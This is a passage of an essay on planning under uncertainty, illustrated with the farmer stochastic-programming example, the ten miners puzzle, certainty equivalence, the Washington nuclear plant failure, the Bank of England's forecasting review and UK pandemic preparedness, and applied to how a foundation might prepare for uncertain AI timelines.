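It is easy to invent a table in which a mixture wins, so this example comes from a textbook by Birge and François Louveaux, where it is used to teach mathematics. A farmer has to divide 500 acres between wheat, corn and sugar beet before knowing whether the weather will be good, average or bad. The three outcomes are equally likely, and yields are 20 percent above average in a good year and 20 percent below average in a bad one. The farmer needs some wheat and corn for cattle and must buy whatever the farm doesn't grow. Sugar beet sells for €36 a ton up to a quota of 6,000 tons, and for €10 a ton beyond it.

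The online notebook *Extra* solves the problem by computer. The table gives the farmer's profit in euros under three plans. The figures for the good-year plan follow from the same prices and yields.

| Plan | Good year | Average year | Bad year | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for a good year | 167,667 | 107,683 | 47,700 | 107,683 |
| Best for a bad year | 113,250 | 86,600 | 59,950 | 86,600 |
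| Highest mean profit | 167,000 | 109,350 | 48,820 | 108,390 |

The farmer has the same reason as the foundation to choose the plan with the highest mean profit, even though it isn't the best plan for any of the three kinds of year. In a good year, its profit is close to that of the best plan. In an average year, it makes 109,350, while a plan made for such a year would make 118,600.

The cost of planning for one scenario depends heavily on which one the farmer picks. Planning for a bad year costs €21,790 a year on average, about a fifth of the profit, while planning for a good year costs only about €700. The bad-year plan uses 375 acres for sugar beet so that even a poor harvest fills the quota, but in a good year the farmer then has to sell 3,000 tons at the low price. The good-year plan uses 250 acres for beet, the same as the plan with the highest mean profit. All three years are equally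 likely, so a farmer could not see this difference from the probabilities alone.

A farmer who fears bankruptcy in a bad year has reason to care about that year more than its probability suggests, but doesn't need to plan for it alone. According to the notebook, the farmer can raise the bad-year profit from €48,820 to €56,800 by giving up €1,290 of mean profit. Switching completely to the bad-year plan adds another €3,150 in a bad year but lowers the mean by a further €20,500. Similarly, a foundation that is especially worried about early AI may be able to get most of the protection it wants without spending everything on emergency measures, although higher stakes in the early scenario would also change the payoffs.

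### Ten miners and two shafts

The idea that people should sometimes choose an action they know isn't the best has a long history in philosophy. Parfit (1988), in *What We Together Do*, illustrated it with a case about trapped miners, which he adapted from Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1980). Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, turned the case into a puzzle about the word "ought".

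In Kolodny and MacFarlane's version, ten miners are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Flood water is rising, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live. If they block the other, all the water runs into the miners' shaft and all ten drown. If they block neither, both shafts fill halfway and only the miner lowest in the shaft drowns.

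If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, blocking one saves five of them on average, while blocking neither saves nine. Planning on shaft A therefore loses four more lives on average. A correct guess saves one more miner than leaving both shafts open, but a wrong guess saves nine fewer, so blocking a shaft makes sense only if the rescuers are more than 90 percent sure the miners are in it.

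The rescuers should leave both shafts open even though they know this isn't the best option. Parfit uses the case to reject the rule that people should do whatever is most likely to be best. Like leaving both shafts open, the foundation's mixture has no chance of being best.

*Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) makes the same point with a medical case. A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor skin complaint and has three drugs to choose from. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint but won't cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A, although she knows one of the other two would be better.

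An action that is very likely to be best can still be the wrong choice. Kolodny and MacFarlane describe a driver who reaches a blind intersection on a country road. There is almost certainly no car coming, so speeding through is very likely to be best, but the driver still shouldn't do it because a collision would be so bad. If the only danger were a mud puddle, speeding might be reasonable, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. A planner therefore needs to know how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as which is worse.

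Straub and colleagues give an example of how much a planner can lose by considering only the most likely scenario. The planner has to choose between three protection systems, which cost €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The cheapest will probably withstand whatever happens, so a planner who considers only the most likely scenario buys that one. Its expected damage is €5.31 million, which brings its expected total cost to €18.31 million. The middle system has an expected total cost of €15.84 million, so planning for only the most likely scenario has an expected cost about €2.5 million higher.

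### What philosophers still dispute

The miners case is a puzzle because an argument that looks valid leads to the wrong answer:

1. If the miners are in shaft A, we ought to block shaft A.
2. If the miners are in shaft B, we ought to block shaft B.
3. The miners are in shaft A or in shaft B.

Therefore we ought to block shaft A or we ought to block shaft B.

A foundation could reason the same way about AI. It should fund emergency measures if AI comes early, new institutions if it comes in the middle period, and training if it comes late. AI will come at one of these times, so it seems the foundation should put all its money into one of the three and only has to decide which. As with the miners, this reasoning leaves out the option that is best overall.

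Philosophers disagree about the miners argument. Objectivists accept its conclusion because they think people ought to do what is best in light of all the facts, known and unknown. Subjectivists think that what people ought to do depends on what they know, so they reject the first two steps and accept only weaker versions, which begin "If we know that the miners are in shaft A". Kolodny and MacFarlane object that subjectivism can't explain advice. Someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A can tell the rescuers, "No, you ought to block shaft A", and this seems to contradict what the rescuers believe they ought to do.

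Many philosophers think "ought" has two senses. In *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021), the objective "ought" picks out the best decision, and the subjective "ought" picks out the wisest decision given the evidence. Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that two senses are too few, since an adviser may know more than the rescuers without knowing everything. They solve the puzzle by denying that modus ponens (the rule that "P" and "if P, then Q" together imply Q) holds in every case. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, argues instead that the meaning of "ought" depends on the context. Charlow thinks that rejecting modus ponens doesn't explain the puzzle, and that an explanation has to cover how information changes the ranking of actions. Caso (2026) gives a further account in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic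 Modals*.

The rescuers seem to know that they objectively ought to block a shaft, since blocking the right one would be best. Muñoz and Spencer argue in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* that they should leave both open anyway, so even a known objective "ought" isn't always the better guide. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) replies that the rescuers can't know that they ought to block a shaft, because doing so might mean blocking the wrong one and killing everyone. Both papers agree that blocking a shaft would be irrational. The foundation similarly knows that one of its three specialised actions would beat the mixture by at least 30 points, but this doesn't help unless it can find out which one.

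These disagreements mostly don't change the practical advice. Kolodny and MacFarlane think it is obvious that the rescuers should end up blocking neither shaft, and they expect most moral theories, except perhaps some extreme ones, to agree. An objectivist can also accept that sensible rescuers who don't know where the miners are would leave both shafts open.

### When the loss is small and when it is large

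In the miners case, the rescuers know the exact payoffs, but nobody has measured the payoffs for AI. Fred Feldman argues that philosophers who find utilitarianism impractical won't fix that by turning to expected utility. Even without exact numbers, planners can often estimate how much they would lose by planning for only one scenario.

Nothing is lost if one action is best in every scenario. Straub and colleagues describe a choice between three sites in Switzerland for storing nuclear waste underground. Erosion could expose the waste within the next million years. Some uncertain factors may greatly change the probability of this without changing which site is best, so planners can choose without resolving them. Likewise, whether AI arrives in 2027 or 2028 may not change which action is best for the foundation.

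Planning for one scenario loses little on average if that scenario is very likely, or if the chosen action would do nearly as well as the best action in the others. No action does better in the chosen scenario, so the planner can lose only in the others. The average loss therefore can't exceed the probability that the chosen scenario doesn't occur, multiplied by the largest regret (the shortfall from the best action) in any other scenario. If a planner is 95 percent sure of the scenario, and the action would fall at most 20 points short of the best one in any other, the average loss is at most one point.

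Ord's decision about writing a book falls between these cases. After publishing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, he thought AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. A book with a one-in-five chance of coming too late keeps 80 percent of its value. If his next-best project were worth half as much as a book that came out in time, regardless of when AI arrived, he would lose 30 percent of the book's full value by giving it up. If that project were worth 90 percent as much, he would be right to give up the book. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

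Irreversible actions can make the loss much larger. The table's figures for emergency measures apply only if the foundation can't change course. Suppose it could switch in January 2029, if AI hadn't arrived, and still achieve 60 points in either of the other scenarios. The expected value of starting with emergency measures would be 0.28 × 100 + 0.72 × 60, or 71.2, which is more than the mixture offers. Starting with training doesn't allow the same correction, because if AI arrives early there is no time left to switch. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are already happening, when it will be too late for all but the most hurried responses.

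Even a plan that leads to a large loss may have parts worth keeping. *Analyzing the quality of the expected value solution in stochastic programming* examines plans made for average conditions and finds that a large loss doesn't necessarily make such a plan useless under uncertainty. A foundation that has planned only for early AI may be able to keep some of its emergency measures and spend the rest of the budget on the other efforts.

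Planning for the most likely scenario is the right choice if only complete success counts. If every payoff below 100 in the table were worth nothing, the four expected values would be 28, 35, 37 and 0, and the foundation should put everything into training. Some problems may be like this. For example, a flood wall half as high as the water may protect nobody. A planner who plans for only one scenario for this reason needs to show that partial preparation would achieve nothing.

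### When the chosen scenario comes true

Suppose the foundation spends everything on emergency measures and AI arrives in 2028. The foundation gets 100 points, while the mixture would have given it 65. Many people will conclude that it chose well, even though it had a 72 percent chance of getting 30 points or none when it made the choice.

Parfit distinguishes objective rightness, which depends on an act's result, from subjective rightness, which depends on the evidence. In his example, someone has every reason to believe an act will save a person's life, but it kills that person. The act is objectively wrong but subjectively right. An act can also be objectively right but subjectively wrong. Rescuers who toss a coin, block shaft A and save all ten miners get the best possible result from a decision that was equally likely to kill everyone.

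If three foundations each act on a different scenario, one of them is certain to be right, and it will do better than a fourth foundation that chose the mixture. Anyone who later looks only at the most successful foundation will find one that acted on a single scenario, whichever scenario comes true. A farmer who always plants for a bad year will notice the lost income after enough harvests, but transformative AI will arrive only once, so planners will not have a long run of results in which to see the mistake.

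Success is still some evidence that the foundation knew something others didn't. Suppose that, before AI arrives, an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the foundation has a method that always finds the right scenario, and otherwise assumes that it picked one of the three at random. The foundation then has a 40 percent chance of picking correctly (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3), and the method accounts for a quarter of that. If the foundation turns out to be right, the observer should raise the probability that it has such a method from 10 percent to 25 percent, which leaves a 75 percent chance that it was lucky.

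## When planning on a central forecast works

A planner who works from one number may still be taking many scenarios into account. In the invented AI timeline that runs from 2028 to 2050, every possible date affects the mean, and the 10 percent chance of arrival in 2050 raises it by about two years. But someone who plans for a single scenario set in 2028 would prepare the same way whether the other possible dates were 2029 or 2090.

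A central forecast can also build a track record. A forecaster who publishes a number every quarter soon learns how far off the earlier ones were, and a long run of misses in the same direction is a strong sign that the model is flawed. The writer of a single scenario rarely gets that feedback.

But a planner who prepares only for the mean date ignores how far the other dates are from it. Whether this does harm depends on the consequences of being wrong.

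### When the spread makes no difference

Suppose a planner has to choose a date *d* by which to be ready, and AI arrives at an uncertain date *X* with mean μ. Suppose also that the loss is the squared distance between the two, so that missing by two years in either direction is four times as bad as missing by one. The distance *d* − *X* is the sum of (*d* − μ) and (μ − *X*). Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because *X* is equal to μ on average. What remains is

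expected loss = (*d* − μ)² + variance of *X*.

The planner controls only the first term, which is zero when *d* = μ. The variance adds the same amount to the loss whichever date the planner chooses. The best date is therefore the mean, whether the forecast spans two years or fifty. Economists call this certainty equivalence, because the planner can act as if the mean were certain.

The result holds even when the mean is an unlikely or impossible date. If AI will arrive in either 2028 or 2050, with equal probability, a planner with squared losses should be ready in 2039. A planner who thinks 2039 is the wrong choice must believe that their losses take some other form.

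Herbert Simon showed in *Dynamic Programming Under Uncertainty with a Quadratic Criterion Function* (1956) that the same shortcut works for plans made in several steps, and Henri Theil generalised the result in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning* (1957). For example, a factory manager can set this month's production by using average expected sales in place of the unknown actual figures. For this to work, costs must be quadratic, each unit of action must change the outcome by a known amount, and chance must add to the outcome by an amount whose uncertainty the manager's actions don't affect. Even when these conditions hold, the shortcut covers only the current step, and the manager has to rework the plan next month with new sales figures rather than fix all of it on today's forecast.

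The condition about known effects is easy to break. Suppose a government wants 100 more AI inspectors, and each million pounds trains 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A minister who relies on the average spends £10 million. But if the loss is the squared distance from 100 inspectors, the expected loss from spending £*u* million is (10*u* − 100)² + 25*u*², which is lowest at £8 million. Every extra million also makes the result less predictable, so it is better to aim for somewhat fewer than 100 inspectors. William Brainard made this argument about economic policy in 1967.

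### When being late costs more than being early

Squared losses treat errors in both directions alike, which is often unrealistic for AI. Finishing safety measures a year after the systems that need them arrive is probably much worse than finishing a year before.

Suppose each year of lateness costs nine times as much as each year of earliness. Let F(*d*) be the probability that AI has arrived by date *d*. Putting readiness off by one more day costs nine units if AI has already arrived and saves one unit if it hasn't. At the best date the two balance:

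9 × F(*d*) = 1 × (1 − F(*d*))

F(*d*) = 1/10

The planner should therefore be ready by the 10th percentile of the arrival date, the date by which there is a 10 percent chance that AI has arrived. In general, the right percentile is the cost of being ready a year early divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being ready a year late. If the two costs are equal, that percentile is the median. Business schools teach the same rule for deciding how many newspapers a seller should order.

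The table applies three kinds of loss to the invented timeline. The figures are expected losses, so lower is better.

| Ready by | Squared distance | Equal cost per year | Late costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 (mode and 10th percentile) | 58.9 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 2030 (median) | 45.7 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| 2032.3 (mean) | 40.4 | 4.35 | 21.75 |

Each column has a different best date, although the beliefs about AI are the same in all three. If being late is nine times as bad as being early, planning on the mean is five times as bad as being ready by 2028. 2028 becomes the best date once being late is about 2.3 times as bad, because there is a 30 percent chance that AI arrives that year. In Kokotajlo's forecast of March 2026, the 10th percentile was 2027, three years before the median.

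A planner who gets ready by 2028 for this reason may look just like one who has picked a scenario set in 2028. But the first planner thinks there is a 70 percent chance of being early and has decided that being ready by then is worth the possible wait. If the chance of arrival in 2028 fell to 5 percent, the first planner would follow the rule to a later date, while the second would still plan for 2028.

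Nobody has measured whether the nine-to-one ratio holds for AI, and each extra year of being early may not do the same harm. Ord warns that plans tailored to today's companies and government may be useless by 2035. If preparations do go out of date like this, being ten years early could be much more than ten times as bad as being one year early, and the best date to plan for would be later.

### What it costs to ignore uncertainty

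M. Granger Morgan and Max Henrion's textbook *Uncertainty* (1990) includes a measure of how much a planner loses by relying on a central number, called the expected value of including uncertainty. It equals the expected value of the best decision given the whole distribution, minus the expected value of the decision that would be best if every uncertain quantity were fixed at a central value, usually the median. For the foundation that had to divide its budget between three periods, the median falls in the middle period, so if the foundation ignored uncertainty, it would put everything into new institutions. Including uncertainty is therefore worth 14.15 points.

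In *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, Henrion explains the idea with a traveller who has an early flight and wants to sleep as long as possible. The drive, the walk from the car park and the time at the gate typically add up to 80 minutes. A traveller who treats this figure as exact leaves home 80 minutes before departure, expects to waste no time, and has about a 50 percent chance of missing the plane. When the model includes the uncertainty, leaving about 110 minutes before departure minimises the expected loss. The traveller will then usually have to wait at the gate, but missing the flight would be much worse.

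The median was a good forecast of the journey time. It was a bad basis for deciding when to leave only because missing the flight is so much worse than arriving early. If another flight left every ten minutes and accepted the same ticket, sleeping the extra half hour and ignoring the uncertainty would do little harm.

Calculating the expected value of including uncertainty requires the same distribution and losses that a planner hoped to do without by using one number. A rough estimate is often enough, though. For example, a planner doesn't need a model to see that half the travellers who allow only the median travel time will miss their planes.

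### Four tests, applied to AI timelines

Planners can usually judge whether a central forecast is good enough by asking whether forecasters have been accurate on similar questions, whether the decision would stay the same across the plausible range, whether overestimates and underestimates would do about equal harm, and whether the plan could be changed later. A forecast doesn't always have to meet all four conditions. If the decision is the same across the whole range, it hardly matters that one kind of error would do more harm than the other.

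AI timelines do badly on accuracy. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) uses James Hodges and James Dewar's distinction between models that people can validate and those they can't. Astronomers can trust their predictions of satellite orbits because they can observe the orbits and collect plenty of data, and because the underlying structure stays the same over time and under changed conditions. Long-range energy forecasts lack both kinds of stability because people invent things and change their habits. The problem is worse for AI forecasts, because AI that speeds up AI research changes the process the forecaster is extrapolating. Nobody has a track record of forecasting transformative AI, and forecasts on related questions have erred in both directions. The fastest curves for METR's time horizons were too fast, and the long-run trend was too slow.

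One accurate forecast would not show that central forecasts are reliable either. In 1963 the research institute Resources for the Future published a study that correctly projected American energy use in 1980. As Craig and colleagues explain, it had underestimated growth before the oil crises and missed the slowdown after them, and the two errors cancelled out. Its medium projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, but actual use was 103.

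The same range of forecasts may cross a decision point for one decision but not for another. A company that should protect its models from theft under any timeline can use any forecast for that decision. The decision about Ord's book depends on whether AI arrives within about five years, and almost every published forecast gives substantial probability to both earlier and later arrival. A range that seems to stay on one side of a decision point may also be too narrow. Hudson (1993), in *Analysis of Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand*, objected to a forecast by an American industry body that gave an 80 percent chance that peak demand would grow by between 0.7 and 2.9 percent a year. A decade earlier, the same body had projected growth of 4 percent.

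For many of the most important decisions, erring in one direction is also worse than erring in the other. A government that has no emergency plan when dangerous systems appear may be unable to correct the mistake, while one that prepares too early loses money and perhaps some credibility. The losses are closer to equal for routine choices, such as how many staff an agency should assign to testing new models next year, where too many and too few are both moderately wasteful.

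The agency can also change that staffing decision the following year. By contrast, a foundation that stops funding doctoral students can't later produce the experienced researchers it would have had. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until events are already under way, so a planner who waits for the forecast to settle may run out of time first. A median date for advanced AI may therefore be good enough for next year's budget but a poor basis for a ten-year commitment.

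### The Washington nuclear plants

For a long time, American electricity demand was easy to forecast. It grew by 7.1 percent a year between 1960 and 1972, fast enough to double in about ten years. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reports that most utilities extended the trend without accounting for economic growth or the price of electricity. Then oil prices jumped, and from 1973 to 1982 demand grew by only 2.6 percent a year.

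Forecasters were slow to adjust. In *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989) report that the national projections the industry had published every year since 1974 were too high, and that the industry cut the projected growth rate each year. A chart in NREL's *Analysis Examines Recent Projections of Electric Power Demand* shows the ten-year growth forecast falling from 5.7 percent a year in 1977 to about 2 percent a decade later. Between 1972 and 1983, American utilities cancelled more than 100 nuclear units.

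The most expensive failure was in the Pacific Northwest. The Washington Public Power Supply System, a joint agency of the state's public utilities, had begun three nuclear plants with financial backing from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the Columbia River dams. In 1974 the Supply System agreed to build two more, which the utilities would have to pay for without Bonneville's backing. The accepted regional forecast was that electricity demand would grow by nearly 5 percent a year far into the future.

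That forecast had less support than it seemed to, because the agreement among dozens of utilities partly came from counting Bonneville's own forecasts several times. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a regional planning body, Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities, which passed them on to an industry committee. The committee added them up and reported the total back to Bonneville. Some of the other utilities simply guessed.

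By the summer of 1976 there was good evidence against it. *Energy 1990*, a study Seattle had commissioned, found that conservation could reduce the city's need for power and that people would use less electricity as its price rose. The city council voted in July to stay out of the two new plants. An engineering firm hired by Bonneville concluded that saving electricity could cost as little as one-sixth as much as generating it with nuclear power, but Bonneville held the study back until October. Around the same time, the industry committee cut its forecast of annual growth from 4.9 to 3.9 percent, which lowered the expected growth over ten years from 61 to 47 percent.

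In the same month as Seattle's vote, 88 other utilities signed contracts to pay for the plants even if they were never finished. The estimated cost of all five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. The agency abandoned the two new ones in January 1982. In June 1983 the state's supreme court ruled that Washington's public utilities had lacked the authority to sign the contracts, and in August the agency defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, then the largest municipal default in American history. It finished only one of the five plants, and Bonneville will be paying off debt for the first three until 2044.

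The forecast would have passed a careless version of the accuracy test, because extending the trend had worked well for years. But those were years of cheap electricity and fast economic growth, and by 1976 neither was a safe assumption. Based on the other tests, the utilities should not have planned on this forecast. Credible forecasts disagreed about whether the plants would be needed, and the contracts left the utilities no way to change course.

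The utilities did have an argument for building for more demand than the central forecast. Under the percentile rule, this makes sense if a blackout costs far more than an idle power station. Bonneville appealed to the fear of blackouts when it warned of shortages by the mid-1980s. But this argument supports buying insurance against shortages at a reasonable price, and conservation was cheaper, quicker and easier to stop than building power stations.

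A better demand forecast wouldn't have prevented the whole disaster. The Council also blames builders who designed the plants while building them, record interest rates, and an agency that borrowed to pay the interest on earlier debt. The Council isn't neutral, since Congress created it in 1980 through a law that gives conservation priority over nuclear power. Still, the utilities joined the last two plants largely because they believed the region would need the power.

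### The Bank of England after the Bernanke review

The Bank of England is in a much better position to use a central forecast. Its Monetary Policy Committee sets interest rates to keep inflation at 2 percent, meets eight times a year and can reverse a small mistake at the next meeting. The Bank also has a long record of forecasts to check. But it badly underestimated how much the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would raise prices, as the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* recounts. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its methods.

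Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and other British forecasters. His main objections were therefore to the Bank's outdated software and models and to the way it used the forecast. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) similarly found that, despite large recent errors, the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks.

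He recommended that the Bank keep its central forecast but give it less emphasis. One reason is that the Bank builds the forecast on outside assumptions, including the interest rates that financial markets expect. If the committee doesn't believe these assumptions, the forecast isn't its best guess. The forecast also gives the most likely outcome, whereas certainty equivalence calls for the mean, and the two differ when the risks are mostly on one side.

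Bernanke wanted the committee to discuss alternative scenarios regularly and publish a selection of them. If the main danger is higher inflation than expected, he explains, the committee might "take out some 'insurance'" by setting policy tighter than the central forecast alone would justify. Scenarios can help show how much damage the tighter policy would prevent. He also recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts, which surround the forecast with widening bands of probability, because they had weak foundations and the public paid them little attention. He suggested replacing them with a section on past errors and current risks. The drawback is that a scenario without a probability shows how bad an outcome would be but not how much to do to guard against it.

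The Bank of England (2024) welcomed the review. By November 2025 it was publishing scenario projections alongside its central one (data released with the *Monetary Policy Report*, Bank of England, 2025). In April 2026 it replaced the central forecast with three scenarios. Reuters (2026) attributed the change to uncertainty over the Iran war, which had driven up energy prices.

In the April edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), inflation peaked at a little over 3.5 percent in scenarios A and B, but went above 6 percent in scenario C, which had much higher energy prices. Simple policy rules would set much higher interest rates in C than in the other two. The report notes that these rules assume "everyone knows exactly which scenario is going to unfold", but nobody knew that at the time. The committee compared the harm from reacting too little with the harm from reacting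 too much, rather than following the path for any one scenario, and voted 8–1 to leave the rate at 3.75 percent.

The Bank of England had returned to a central projection by July. Its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presented the projection as a "reasonable baseline" alongside two scenarios, one with another sharp rise in energy prices and one with weaker demand. Inflation in September was 0.4 percentage points above the July projection, and the Bank now expected it to peak at around 5 percent in mid-2027, higher than in the earlier scenarios A and B but lower than in C. The committee raised the rate to 4 percent. If inflation spreads to wages next year, critics will argue that the committee should have acted sooner, but it could wait for six months of evidence on energy prices because it could still raise the rate by a quarter point in November.

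## Policies built on one scenario: pandemics, defence and climate

The Bank of England can change its interest rate eight times a year. Governments preparing for pandemics, wars or a hotter climate can't correct their plans as quickly, because laboratories, submarines and sea walls take years to build. Planners in all three fields have relied heavily on a single scenario.

### An influenza plan and a coronavirus

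*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The inquiry rejected the view, held by many people in Britain and abroad in 2019, that the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the inquiry, which has legal power to demand documents and testimony.

The scenario behind those preparations came from the national risk assessment, a classified list of emergencies the country might face. Officials grouped similar dangers and described each group with one "reasonable worst-case scenario", which was meant to be challenging but plausible. Each scenario had to represent the consequences of its whole group and be likely enough to include, which in 2014 and 2016 meant at least a 1 in 20,000 chance within five years. For infectious diseases, officials chose two scenarios,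 an influenza pandemic and a far smaller outbreak of some other new disease.

| Risk assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: casualties | Other new disease: deaths | Other new disease: casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

Covid-19 fell between the two scenarios. By June 2023, the UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving the disease, over 1,100 times as many as in the smaller scenario of 2019 and a little over a quarter as many as in the influenza scenario. The comparison with influenza understates Covid-19's severity, because the Covid-19 deaths occurred despite lockdowns and vaccines, while the influenza scenario assumes no countermeasures.

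Officials based the smaller scenario on SARS, a coronavirus that infected about 8,100 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774 of them. In 2013 the government's expert committee on dangerous pathogens advised that another such outbreak was probable, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact more precisely. The health department still used SARS as its only model, which Hallett calls a significant error. Few people caught SARS without showing symptoms, so health workers could find and isolate most of those who were infectious, but nobody had grounds to assume that the next new virus would be as easy to detect.

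Neither scenario gave planners a reason to build a large system for testing people and tracing their contacts. In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill whatever the government did. Officials had left out countermeasures because their effect was hard to predict. In the SARS scenario, basic contact tracing stopped the outbreak after a few thousand cases, so a small team was enough. Neither scenario covered a disease that spread as widely as influenza but called for tracing on a huge scale.

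Hallett also found no UK-wide plan that covered compulsory quarantine, contact tracing or border controls for an outbreak of SARS or a similar disease. Risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 had repeatedly referred to a national plan for SARS, but the government could not produce one when she asked, and she is not satisfied that it ever existed. She received only two interim plans, which health agencies had written in 2003 and 2014. The side effects of closing much of the economy had not been fully examined either. In April 2022 a government board called this a significant gap, and noted that lockdown was partly why national output had fallen by 25 percent between February and April 2020.

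When the pandemic came, the government virtually abandoned its only pandemic strategy, which dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza. According to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*, Hallett called February 2020 a "lost month" in her second report and said that ministers had relied in part on misleading assurances that the country was ready. The choice of scenario was only part of the problem. Hallett also blames a tangle of committees, advisers who thought alike, and ministers who acted too slowly. Hospitals were already near capacity and the population was in poor health. Nobody has estimated how many deaths a wider set of scenarios would have prevented.

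The worst case also caused trouble because people read it as a forecast. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that Mark Sedwill, the head of the civil service in early 2020, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act because it concentrated on how likely the worst case was and paid too little attention to what would probably happen. Deirdre Hine had warned of this confusion ten years earlier, in a review of the response to the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

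### Was influenza an arbitrary choice?

Officials had good reasons to put influenza first. Experts across the Western world thought it was the greatest large-scale threat to health, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the Inquiry that it is still the biggest predictable pathogen threat. A 2018 briefing for the new health secretary put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3 percent a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century. That implies about a one in four chance of at least one in any decade.

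The same briefing gave 750,000 deaths as the reasonable worst case. The 3 percent was the yearly chance of an influenza pandemic of any size, but a reader could easily take it to be the chance of the worst case. The deadliest of the three pandemics, in 1918, killed about 228,000 people in the UK, and the other two killed roughly 5,000 and 37,500. Even allowing for the smaller population of the time, none was as bad as the worst case.

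The evidence therefore supported treating influenza as the leading threat, ahead of any other single disease. The weak step was assuming that the influenza scenario represented all pandemics well enough to make a separate plan unnecessary. Drug companies already make antiviral drugs for influenza and update its vaccine every year, so planners can concentrate on treating the sick until a new vaccine arrives. For a new coronavirus there may be no drug or vaccine, which makes slowing the spread much more important. The evidence did not justify leaving out a third scenario in which a new virus reached pandemic scale.

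Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the risk assessment, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything and that her unit did not have the staff to work through several pandemic scenarios. She argued that the government should instead use good risk assessment to identify the capabilities the country needs and then adapt them quickly. The last part of this argument is the weakest, because the country can only adapt capabilities it has, and it had no tracing system it could quickly enlarge. Working through one more scenario would also have taken very little effort compared with the harm it might have revealed.

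Some of the criticism is certainly hindsight. For example, an expert witness said in 2023 that a coronavirus pandemic had been "a reasonable bet" before 2020. He and a colleague told the Inquiry that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, and Hallett agrees. But she rejects several departments' claim that the pandemic was an unforeseeable "black swan". SARS had already spread between countries, and MERS, another coronavirus, had caused a major outbreak in South Korean hospitals in 2015.

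Two of the government's chief scientific advisers criticised its risk assessment method before 2020. Mark Walport wrote to the prime minister in October 2013 that departments used the assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but only patchily to prevent them. He repeated the point twice in 2014. His successor, Patrick Vallance, complained in July 2019 that the method did not show how one risk could set off another. Although neither letter predicted a coronavirus pandemic, both identified faults that officials could have corrected without knowing which disease would come next.

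### What the British government has changed

In the third of her ten recommendations, Hallett asks the UK's governments to stop relying on single reasonable worst-case scenarios. She wants them to assess a wider range that represents the different risks and how severe each could be, consider how to prevent an emergency as well as how to cope with it, and take account of what the country is able to do. She also wants them to give less weight to likelihood, since it is hard to estimate and very unlikely events can do enormous damage. This is a good reason to include unlikely scenarios, but it is hard to decide how much money each scenario deserves without some judgement of its likelihood.

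The government had already added more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases to its risk assessment in 2022. In its reply to the Inquiry, the UK Government (2025) accepted the need to keep improving the assessment and agreed that plans should not rest on a single scenario. In the *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), the Cabinet Office promised to review the method from late 2025, partly to make additional scenarios more prominent. It also announced a trial with the Royal Academy of Engineering, in which officials would assess the country's ability to respond to a broader range of scenarios.

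In March 2026 the UK replaced its 2011 influenza plan with a new strategy backed by about £1 billion, according to National Health Executive's *UK overhauls pandemic preparedness with new strategy*. The government now aims to have tested response plans ready for five routes of transmission: through the air, by mouth, by touch, through blood or sex, and through insects or other living carriers. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026) still lists respiratory diseases as the most likely cause of the next pandemic, but notes that HIV, the last major pandemic to spread in another way, still has no vaccine. A national rehearsal, Exercise Pegasus, deliberately used a scenario unlike any recent pandemic, and its full findings are due in winter 2026, according to the Association of Directors of Public Health's *Pandemic Preparedness strategy published* (2026).

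DHSC still quotes a single reasonable worst case, in which half the population falls ill, 1.34 million people go to hospital and 840,000 die. The figures describe a respiratory pandemic that nobody tries to slow down. Planners can use them to estimate how many hospital beds or burial places the country might need, but, like the 2019 influenza figures, they don't show how much a good response could achieve.

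### One standard war

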